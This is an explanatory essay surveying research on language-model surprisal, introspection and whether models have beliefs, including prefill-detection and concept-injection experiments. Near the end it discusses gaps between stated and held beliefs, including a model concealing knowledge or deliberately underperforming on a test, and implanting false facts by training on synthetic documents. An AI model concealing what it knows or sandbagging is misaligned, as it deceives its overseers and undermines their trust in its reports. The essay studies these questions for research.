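An event in a story can be ordinary in itself but conflict with something several sentences earlier. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*. They compared the token probabilities and activations of six open-weight language models with the models' answers to questions about the same stories.

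### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

In one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. The incoherent version first describes her as a health nut and strict vegetarian, and the coherent version as someone who never worries about her diet. The two versions are otherwise identical. Psychologists had written 18 such pairs for research on human reading. The team drafted seven more with the chatbot Claude and revised them with psychologists. In 15 of the 25 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event clashes with its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert.

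They began with *perplexity*, which is average surprisal on a different scale:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

An average of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers calculated perplexity for the critical sentence, such as the one in which Mary orders. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the two versions using the activations at the last token of that sentence, and again at the last token of the story. They also had each model rate the coherence of the whole story from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt.

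The first four columns of figures show each method's percentage accuracy at separating coherent from incoherent stories. The last two show the average ratings.

| Model | Perplexity | Probe, critical sentence | Probe, end of story | Answers about coherence | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 67 | 59 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 94 | 82 | 77 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
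| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 80 | 68 | 72 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83 | 96 | 82 | 71 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85 | 85 | 60 | 52 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 77 | 84 | 63 | 74 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes did well at the critical sentence, but by the end of the story they were only slightly better than guessing in the four smaller models. Three of those models also rated the two versions nearly the same. The gap in ratings was largest for Llama 3.1 70B, at almost two points, and was more than one point for Qwen3 8B.

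De Langis and colleagues conclude that models may register incoherence internally without being able to report it reliably. The table supports this best for the three Llama models, whose answers were 12 to 33 points less accurate than their perplexity. The two small Qwen models' answers were about as accurate as their perplexity.

The comparison also favours the internal measures, because the researchers knew which sentence mattered and used this to calculate perplexity and train probes, whereas a model asked for a rating had to find that sentence itself. One of the three basic wordings of the question was also unclear, because it asked for the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence. Writing out their reasoning did not reliably help the models. Qwen3 8B, for example, treated it as suspicious that a character called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

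The probes were less accurate at the end of the story, possibly because the information fades. It may instead remain in the activations for the critical sentence, where the model can still use it to answer a later question. The researchers point out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best ratings and the best probe accuracy at the end, which fits the fading explanation. But the probes were just as accurate at the end in Qwen2.5 72B, whose ratings differed by only 0.7 points.

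### Incoherent or only unexpected?

The probes might detect that a cheeseburger is unexpected without detecting that it contradicts anything. To test this, the researchers used a third version of the stories, which still mentions a vegetarian but explains the contradiction away. Mary's friend Joan has overheard people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. Probes separated these stories from the incoherent ones with only 41 to 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 to 92 per cent for the ordinary coherent stories.

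The researchers suggest that the models may represent how expected an event is rather than whether it makes sense. If that were the whole explanation, the probes should easily have separated the explained stories, with their unexpected cheeseburger, from the ordinary coherent ones, but they scored only 43 to 54 per cent. It is strange that the probes separated two groups well but could not separate the third from either. With so few stories, they may just have had too little data.

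De Langis and colleagues also report that models react more strongly to clashes with a setting than to clashes with a trait, and suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge than on the story. The perplexity figures are weak evidence for this difference. In Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity on the original 18 pairs rose from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. The rise for settings is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity almost doubled in both cases, so average surprisal rose by slightly less than one bit per token. In two of the six models, perplexity rose by a larger factor for traits. The probes, however, generally did better on settings.

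People supposedly don't show this difference, because they took about the same time to read the critical sentences in both kinds of story. But the researchers did not test whether an incoherent sentence slowed people down more in one kind of story than in the other, which they would need to do to support that claim.

### Contradictions and repeated words

Direct contradictions need less interpretation than stories. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) put pairs of sentences into the frame "Since …, therefore …" and averaged the surprisal of the content words in the second sentence. They tested four models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On a standard set of human-written pairs, a random contradictory pair had higher surprisal than a random non-contradictory pair 67 to 70 per cent of the time.

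For facts about capitals, languages and software, the figure was at least 98 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the models register contradiction. They have learned that the capital of Malta is Valletta, so "The capital of Malta is Brasília" is surprising even with no sentence before it. In one example, "Brasília" had a surprisal of 18.1 and "Valletta" 0.16. When the false statement came first, the surprisal of the true answer rose to 2.5, and when the researchers added "since" and "therefore", it rose to 12.8. The models' expectations depended on the premise as well as on the facts, especially when the wording linked the two sentences.

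Surprisal can also be low for a contradiction that the model identifies when asked. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", a small Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although it correctly answered a direct question about the contradiction. Shi and colleagues attribute this to words that often occur together. But another room is also a reasonable prediction about the text, because a writer has little reason to repeat that John is in the bedroom. The model more clearly failed with negation, giving "kitchen" a low surprisal in "John is in the kitchen" even after the premise "John is not in the kitchen".

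Merely mentioning a word can make it less surprising later in a text. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten language models in *When Context Misleads* (2026), using short Dutch stories. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. In another version, the fruit she doesn't eat is a green pear. Both stories are incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before, but "apple" had lower surprisal in all ten models when the earlier text mentioned one. Its surprisal was lower still when Megan had eaten an apple the day before.

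People make a similar mistake. In eye-tracking studies, they read the critical word faster if the story had mentioned it, even when the word made the story incoherent. A linear probe on a small Dutch model identified which of four versions of the story the model had processed about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Many of the probe's errors involved the version with the misleading apple. The 72 per cent figure is probably a little high, because Takmaz and colleagues reported the best test result from 40 rounds of training.

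Trott and colleagues avoided this problem in their false-belief stories by mentioning both hiding places equally often. The cheeseburger stories are less tightly matched, because a sentence about someone who doesn't care about nutrition may make fast food more likely later, whoever orders it. The version with Joan's mistake could have controlled for this, but de Langis and colleagues used it only with the probes.

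### Surprisal in the activations

A surprisal score doesn't show that the network itself represents how unexpected a token was. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a representation in Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the activations at one layer, sorted them by the surprisal of the token just processed, and averaged them in groups. The averages formed an ordered curve from low surprisal to high, so the activations after each token encode how unexpected that token was.

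To find out whether surprisal affects what the model predicts next, they compared entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, before and after adding a token. Call the entropy before it H, the token's surprisal S, and the entropy after it H′. Entropy is average surprisal, so the *relative excess surprise*, (S − H) / H, is positive if the token was more surprising than the model's uncertainty implied. The researchers kept the preceding text fixed, added tokens ranging from very likely to unlikely, and found a roughly linear relation:

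(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 2, a is 0.2 and β is 0. A token with a surprisal of 2 leaves the entropy unchanged, while a token with a surprisal of 5 raises it by 30 per cent, to 2.6. If β is −0.3, the first token lowers the entropy to 1.4 and the second leaves it at 2.

The slope, a, was similar when the model was about to reply in a chat, when it processed web text, and when the base model processed the same web text. But β was strongly negative only in the chat, where the model became more certain after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

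This relation alone doesn't show that the network uses its representation of surprisal. An unusual word may just lead to text that is harder to predict. Dividing both sides by H also creates some correlation when the researcher combines texts with different values of H, because a low H makes both sides larger.

Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the model's activations towards different levels of surprisal. For each level, they subtracted the overall average activations from the average at that level, and added half of the difference to the activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. Steering towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering towards low surprisal reduced it, even though the tokens in the text stayed the same.

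They also found directions that encode the entropy of the model's next prediction. Steering along these across their full range, 0.93 nats, changed the entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) So a researcher could read both surprisal and entropy from the activations, but the network seems to use only the representation of surprisal to set its uncertainty. These experiments are better evidence that a model uses a representation than the steering experiments on video models, because the researchers measured the model's predictions instead of a probe's output. They don't know how the network gets from surprisal to entropy.

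### Starting a reply on the wrong topic

A post-trained model is more certain when it continues its own text than when it continues a similar answer by another model. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by swapping replies among five models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show the effect.

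The researchers suspected that a model's plans contribute to this, so they used *prefilling*, writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. They made eight pairs of requests, each with an open version and a specific one. In one pair, the open request was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the specific one asked the model to describe haggis and explain why it finds it interesting. Given each open request 50 times, the post-trained model tended to choose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. This suggests that the post-trained model had largely settled on a topic before writing anything.

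They then started the reply with "Haggis is" after both requests and let the model continue. Those words suit the specific request, but the model probably wouldn't have chosen them for the open one. In the post-trained model, entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open request in all eight pairs. In the base model, it was lower after the open request, so open requests don't simply make the rest of the reply harder to predict.

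This is close to a violation-of-expectation test because the opening words are the same, and the request determines whether they fit what the model would have generated. The higher entropy is an implicit reaction, since nobody has asked the model about the mismatch.

### A separate mechanism for the report

Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone else had written the opening of its reply. They told it there was a 50 per cent chance of this, and had it answer the request, examine its answer for signs of this prefilling and give a verdict. In five of the eight subjects, short openings reliably led it to report prefilling, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

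A language model stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers let the model answer the open request with the haggis opening in place, then replaced the keys and values for that request with those from the request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting prefilling fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

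The reverse also worked. The model chose its own food and wrote a reply without prefilling, and the researchers then replaced the stored numbers for its open request with those for the haggis request. The model then wrongly reported prefilling. The researchers produced such false reports in all eight subjects, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

The replacement could change the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished answering and was about to examine its reply. By then, the model had already processed the opening and made its predictions, and the researchers had left the activations for the reply unchanged. If the verdict had depended only on surprisal registered earlier, a replacement this late should have made no difference. The model seems to compare the request with the reply only when it needs to give a verdict.

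In a more direct test, the researchers split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions that encode surprisal and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. They conclude that the explicit report uses a different mechanism from the implicit reaction.

A model can react to an unexpected opening and also report that the opening was not its own, without the report describing the reaction. So if a model's answers agree with its surprise, that doesn't show that it has access to its own surprise, and a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that it is hiding something.

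I think the evidence for separate mechanisms is good, but the researchers claim more about the explicit one than the experiment shows. They say the model compares the reply with its stored intention. But the numbers they replaced also encode the request. After the replacement, the model may have been processing the transcript as though the user had asked about haggis, in which case "Haggis is" is a natural way to begin. It could reach the right verdict by checking whether the reply suits the request, as an outside reader might, with no record of what it had intended to say.

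### Lindsey's introspection experiments

An earlier study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), separates these explanations better. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked if this was intentional, the models usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a vector representing bread to the activations for the earlier sentence. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

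The text had not changed, and at suitable strengths the model could still copy the sentence correctly. Adding vectors for unrelated words did not have the same effect, nor did adding the bread vector after the answer. This suggests the model was using its earlier activations, rather than just judging whether the word suited the sentence.

In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Detection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, while the bread test worked best slightly past the middle, so even two kinds of explicit report seem to use different mechanisms. Lindsey stresses that detection usually failed and that models may invent the details they add to a correct report.

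Other researchers have since studied these reports in open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something had been added but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B for detecting an added concept and for naming it.

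Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, separated a model's decision to report a change from its information about where the change was. They added a concept at one of ten places in a text and had models with 4 to 12 billion weights name the place or answer "none". A group of components in the middle layers affected whether the models reported any change, and one or two components in a later layer helped select the place. When the researchers reset the middle group to its normal state, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later components still carried information about the place. A model can therefore have specific information about a change in its activations and still report that nothing happened.

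Post-training seems to make accurate answers about a model's own activations possible, but it may also make those answers less informative. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the researchers had added one. Only the post-trained version distinguished the two cases, but it detected just 11 per cent of concepts added at one strength. Removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 64 per cent and false reports from zero to 7 per cent. The researchers suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts, and that this also suppresses accurate reports.

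### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models much less capable than the best current ones. De Langis and colleagues tested no model with more than 72 billion parameters, Shi and colleagues none with more than 4 billion, and Asvin G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports only in Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024. The experiments also used simple requests, whereas current models often work as agents and process long stretches of web pages, files and program output between their own messages. Nobody knows how the implicit reaction behaves in that setting.

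Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted into its replies text that argued for the other option. They recorded whether the model later said the text was not its own, and whether it went back to its usual preference.

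In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised inserted text as foreign or went back to its own preference, but not both. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it often recognised the text as foreign but followed it anyway (28 per cent of trials). When they inserted a whole earlier reply, it more often went back to its preference without identifying the reply as foreign (also 28 per cent). Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models more likely to identify it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. The models rarely mentioned foreign text unless asked.

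These results resemble the split in Llama between an implicit reaction and an explicit report, but they are weaker evidence of two mechanisms. A model that goes back to indie games may not have reacted to the inserted text at all, since it would have chosen indie games anyway. Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they could not check whether unexpected text had changed the model's activations or uncertainty.

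## When an expectation counts as a belief

Even when a model's answers agree with its surprise, that is not enough to show that it believes something. The inference from surprise to belief has five steps:

1. The model's surprise is higher at a violation than at the matched event.
2. The violation itself causes the difference.
3. The model therefore expects the rule to hold in the video or text it receives.
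4. It expects this because it stores the information that the rule holds in the world.
5. It uses the same information in other tasks.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to say that the model believes the rule.

Step 1 is a measurement. Researchers can test step 2 with controls such as Baillargeon's version without a box, and step 3 then follows almost by definition. No matched pair can test step 5, because that step concerns what the model does elsewhere.

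Step 4 is fairly safe for a video model. Apart from cartoons and special effects, footage obeys the laws of physics, so predicting footage well requires predicting physical events well. A language model, however, also learns to predict novels, jokes, lies and honest mistakes. Its expectations are about what a text will say, which may differ from what is true. For example, it may expect one face of a fair die more than the others just because writers favour it.

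### One false sentence in three places

Take the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". It could appear in an encyclopedia, in a novel in which the government has moved to Sydney, or in the mouth of Dan, whom the text has introduced as a habitual liar. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Canberra and Sydney are the only possible answers. Let b be the probability that the model in effect gives to Canberra really being the capital, and s the probability that the speaker tells the truth. Then

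P(speaker says "Canberra") = s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

If b is 0.95, and s is 0.99 for the encyclopedia and 0.05 for Dan, a model that takes the speaker into account should give roughly these probabilities. The figures for the novel are a guess, because the answer there depends on the story.

| Source of the sentence | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Surprisal of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.94 | 0.06 | 4.1 bits |
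| Novel | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.2 bits |
| Dan | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.2 bits |

A researcher who tested only the encyclopedia would conclude that the model believes the capital is Canberra, and one who tested only Dan would conclude that it believes the capital is Sydney. Each surprisal measures only how unexpected an answer is to the model in one text. The three together are better evidence of what it believes, because a model can't predict which answer a liar will avoid unless it has some information about which answer is true. If the model had the fact wrong (b = 0.05), it would expect "Sydney" from the encyclopedia and "Canberra" from Dan. If it had no information (b = 0.5), it would give each answer a probability of 0.5 from either speaker.

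Sydney is a poor choice of wrong answer, though, because many people think it is the capital. A model might have learned only that unreliable speakers make popular mistakes. The capital of France is a better test, because someone who is guessing will probably say "Paris", but a liar who knows the answer will say something else. The novel needs a similar control. If the story has changed only Australia, the model should still expect its characters to find the French government in Paris. If "Lyon" also becomes more likely, the model may just expect any kind of false statement in fiction.

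### Do models allow for the speaker?

Training on text might teach a model to separate true statements from false ones because false statements tend to occur together, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict the next statement.

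Researchers built an artificial language in which statements come in pairs, either both true or both random. If 80 per cent of the pairs are true, a model that ignores whether the first statement was true can give the right ending of the second a probability of only about 0.8. A model that checks the first statement can be nearly certain after a true one and spread its probability widely after a false one, which lowers its loss by up to 0.72 bits per prediction. In one experiment, small networks memorised the facts within 1,000 training steps and began to separate true from false after about 7,500.

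Llama 3 8B, which learned from ordinary text, behaves similarly. The probability it gave to a sentence's correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.5 when the sentence followed two false sentences about people's languages instead of two true ones. Shifting the activations along the direction that separates true sentences from false ones tended to raise that probability again. So the model's predictions depended on something close to truth. But Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their artificial language as whatever the training data usually contain, and a popular misconception can meet that definition and still be false.

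Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used a simple version of the comparison between speakers. They measured the probability of the same claim after a description of factually true statements and after a description of factually false ones, then took the difference:

contrast = log P(claim | "true") − log P(claim | "false")

A rare name or a clumsy phrase lowers both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels when they are contrasted. On true and false statements in eight languages, this contrast ranked a random true statement above a random false one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 and 60 per cent for each probability alone. This supports varying the source, but 69 per cent is not high, and a method that asked the models directly did equally well.

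Sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" test whether models distinguish saying something from vouching for it. Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense in two settings. In one, a character called Robin asserted the whole sentence. In the other, she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the rest as her own comment. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentences 53 percentage points more often in the worksheet setting, compared with a difference of only 6 points for an ordinary sentence. However, some models mentioned Moore by name in over 89 per cent of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a remembered rule about the paradox.

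Models can also mix up sources. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. Fan fiction still influenced 7 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries when the reliable source was the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and 25 per cent when it was Wikipedia. So if a model gives similar probabilities for the encyclopedia and for Dan, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but lose track of who is speaking.

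### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann came to this question by showing that two methods of reading beliefs from activations did not work. For one method, Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, but their examples contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

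Burns and colleagues had trained probes without labels, by looking for a property that a statement and its negation can't share. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. Truth is such a property, but so is "believed by most Westerners", and the method doesn't favour either one.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

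**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. A surprise test can check a version of this on its own, by counting how often the false statement in a pair has the higher surprisal. But researchers can only use facts that people agree on, and for those facts the true statement is also the one that is easy to verify online and often written down.

**Coherence** means that the beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing. Researchers can use surprisal to check part of this. Degrees of belief in a statement and its negation should add up to one, but the probabilities of the two sentences as text are both tiny and have no fixed sum. Researchers can still check whether a model's preferences agree with each other. A model that prefers "Seven is larger than two" to "Two is larger than seven" should also prefer "Two is smaller than seven" to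 "Seven is smaller than two".

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change sensibly as evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the changes that probability theory requires.

**Uniformity** means that the same representation, read in the same way, works for cities, numbers, people and everything else. A surprise test can succeed on all these subjects without showing that a single representation produces the results. Even two models with nearly the same surprisals may compute them differently. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. The models' final probabilities for words that people had suggested as sentence endings correlated at 0.92, but these probabilities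 built up gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2.

**Use** means that the representation guides what the model does in the way a belief would. An expectation affects the next token, but that is a very narrow use. Surprisal therefore can't replace interventions like the one Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, in which we ask a model what to take on a walk in the rain and shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that information to give advice.

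A surprise test can check accuracy and partly check coherence, but it can't check uniformity or use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activations reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and the probes worked across subjects when their training data were diverse. These results give some support to the view that models have beliefs, but the evidence came from the models' activations rather than from surprise tests.

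### The case for mere association

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. Murray Shanahan wrote that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

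The reply is sound, but a more careful sceptic can accept it and still reject the inference from surprise. Training adjusts a model's probabilities to match text, and surprisal is just another way of writing those probabilities. An enormous table could list how often each word follows each context. It would give "Sydney" a high surprisal in an encyclopedia and a low one when Dan is speaking, because printed text includes many liars. The table would pass every surprise test that a model with beliefs could pass, so passing can't show which of the two we have.

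This argument is correct about surprisal alone, but it is less convincing as a description of real models, because the table would have to be very large. With 1,000 facts and 20 kinds of speaker, it would need 20,000 entries, whereas a network that stores each fact once, and one rule for each kind of speaker, needs 1,020. A network that handles new combinations of fact and speaker probably stores facts and rules separately in something like this way. The sceptic may call that association too, but if the word covers any learned information that a system can combine with other information, an association can also be a belief.

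There is also evidence that networks represent more than next-word probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models on sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Two hidden states may make the same symbol likely now but different symbols likely later, so an ideal observer would keep a probability for each state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations. In cases where the state probabilities theoretically contain more information than the next-symbol probabilities, the probes recovered them more accurately than next-symbol probabilities alone would allow. However, this information is about the process that produced the sequence, and a model could represent the source of a text very well without having a view about whether the text is true.

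### Making the link testable

Psychologists have a related problem with people. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader spends on a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this predicts nothing until someone says whose probabilities to use. For almost any pattern of difficulty d, one can construct probabilities q that fit it exactly:

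q(word) = exp(−d(word)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−d) over all possible words

Taking logarithms gives −log q(word) = d(word) + log Z, so surprisal is a linear function of difficulty, as the theory requires. For three possible words with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 (using natural logarithms). If the difficulties were 3, 1 and 2 instead, a different set of probabilities would fit equally well.

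Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers avoided the problem by assuming that the right probabilities were those of the text people write. That made the theory testable, since better models of text should then predict reading times better. Later studies found that this holds only up to a point, beyond which larger models do worse. Cotterell proposes an independent model of the reader, for example one based on memory limits that psychologists have measured without using reading times. Biologists faced the same difficulty with "survival of the fittest", which is circular if "fittest" just means "those that survive". They solved it by tying fitness to an organism's physical traits.

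Researchers can compute an AI model's own probabilities, so they don't have to guess whose to use. But they still have freedom in choosing which beliefs to infer from its surprisal. In the Australian example, a probability of 0.10 for "Canberra" fits a model that has the fact right and expects a liar (b = 0.95, s = 0.05) as well as it fits one that has the fact wrong and expects an honest speaker (b = 0.05, s = 0.95). Wilder makes the same point about behaviour in general in *do llms have beliefs*, writing that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain anything a system does.

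A researcher could resolve this by estimating s for Dan separately, from a hundred other facts so basic that the model almost certainly has them right. The encyclopedia then gives an estimate of b for the fact in question, and the two estimates together predict what the model expects Dan to say. If they are 0.05 and 0.95, the prediction for "Canberra" is 0.10, and a measured value of 0.50 would count against it. This method assumes that the model is right about obvious things, which is roughly how Herrmann and Levinstein justify their accuracy condition. Philosophers make the same assumption about a speaker whose language they don't yet understand.

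Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on decisions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different responses, some of them probability estimates and others decisions. For example, they asked whether to test a patient if the threshold is a 33 per cent risk, and whether to test if missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test. Those two instructions should lead to the same decision.

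They then used one kind of response to infer a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other kind of response. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For these models, a rule fitted to some ways of posing the decision also worked on one it had not been fitted to. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone, at least for yes-or-no questions and strong models.

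Surprisal was not among the 16 responses, but researchers could add it. They could write two endings to a story about each patient, one where the test finds kidney disease and one where it doesn't, and measure the model's surprisal at each. If the number inferred from a model's decisions also predicted its surprisal, that would be good evidence that both depend on the same information, as step 5 requires. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend using a range of measures to compare models with people, because a match on one measure could come from many mechanisms.

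### What post-training adds

Inferring beliefs from expectations is harder with an assistant, because its probabilities also reflect which replies the developers rewarded. Training may have made "I'm not certain" more probable even though the model has lost no information about the answer.

A researcher could treat the assistant as another speaker, like the encyclopedia or Dan, and estimate how often it tells the truth, but that rate may vary by subject. Dan lies about everything, whereas an assistant's training may have affected its answers on only some subjects. It might be right about capital cities 99 per cent of the time and still give a trained answer about politics, its developer or its own abilities. A value of s measured on capitals would then be wrong for the subjects where a researcher most wants to know whether the answers match the model's beliefs.

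Srey and colleagues found that their contrast ranked true statements above false ones 74 per cent of the time in models without post-training, and 65 per cent of the time in post-trained models that received the text in their usual chat format. The drop was larger for the method that asked models directly. But post-training doesn't always make a model's beliefs harder to read. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the belief inferred from their other responses.

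Researchers could avoid the assistant's voice by placing the sentence in an encyclopedia entry or a conversation between two strangers. This probably helps, but training a model on replies can also change the probabilities it gives to other kinds of text, because the same weights produce them all. Researchers could also test the model from before post-training, if the developer has released it, though its beliefs may differ from the assistant's. Smolin and Wilder found that the belief inferred from a model can shift even while the model reasons about a single case. To find out how well any of these methods works, researchers need models with known beliefs, which they can get by training a particular belief into a model.

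## Finding gaps between stated and held beliefs

A chatbot might tell users to bake cakes at 450 °F even though its surprise at events in stories suggests it has learned the usual 350 °F. Such a gap can have at least four causes and isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. The different causes require different tests.

### Four causes of a gap

| Cause | In the cake example | What should close the gap |
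|---|---|---|
| The model can't put the knowledge into an answer | It mishandles the question | An easier question |
| It defers to the user | The user has just said that cakes need 450 °F | Removing the user's opinion |
| Its developers trained it to give an approved answer | They rewarded replies that said 450 °F | Testing the model from before post-training |
| It conceals | It has instructions to do badly on a baking test | Removing the reason to conceal |

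Concealing here means that a model uses a piece of information to keep that information out of its answers. Like "surprise", the term doesn't imply a feeling. A model with an approved answer can say 450 °F whether or not it has learned anything about cakes, but a model that conceals has to identify the right answer to avoid it. It may therefore do worse than guessing on a long multiple-choice test. The causes can also overlap, because developers can train a model to conceal.

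### A test procedure

A surprise test for these gaps could have five steps:

1. Choose a proposition, such as "Cakes bake at about 350 °F".
2. Write matched contexts in which the proposition affects what happens next, but nobody asks about it.
3. Measure the model's surprisal at the same ending in each context.
4. Ask the model directly, in several wordings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a model known to lack the belief.

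Contexts that asked about the proposition would measure the stated belief instead. For cakes, the context could be a story in which Anna bakes a cake for half an hour at either 350 °F or 450 °F and takes it out of the oven. Both versions end with "it was burnt". These invented results show why the last step matters:

| Model | Surprisal of "burnt" after 350 °F | After 450 °F | Difference | Answer when asked |
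|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 9 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 450 °F |
| Comparison model | 7 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit | 450 °F |

The comparison model has learned that 450 °F is correct, but it still assigns "burnt" a slightly higher probability after the higher number, perhaps because burning and high temperatures appear together in all sorts of text. This accounts for about 1 bit of the difference in the model under test. The other 4 bits suggest that the tested model has information about cakes that is missing from its answer. Changing one condition at a time, as in the first table, could then show why it is missing.

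The comparison model is the hardest part to get. A model learns most of what it knows in its original training, and an otherwise identical model that missed one particular fact rarely exists. But researchers can make one by training a copy to believe something else.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, usually one per copy. Some were plausible news items and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

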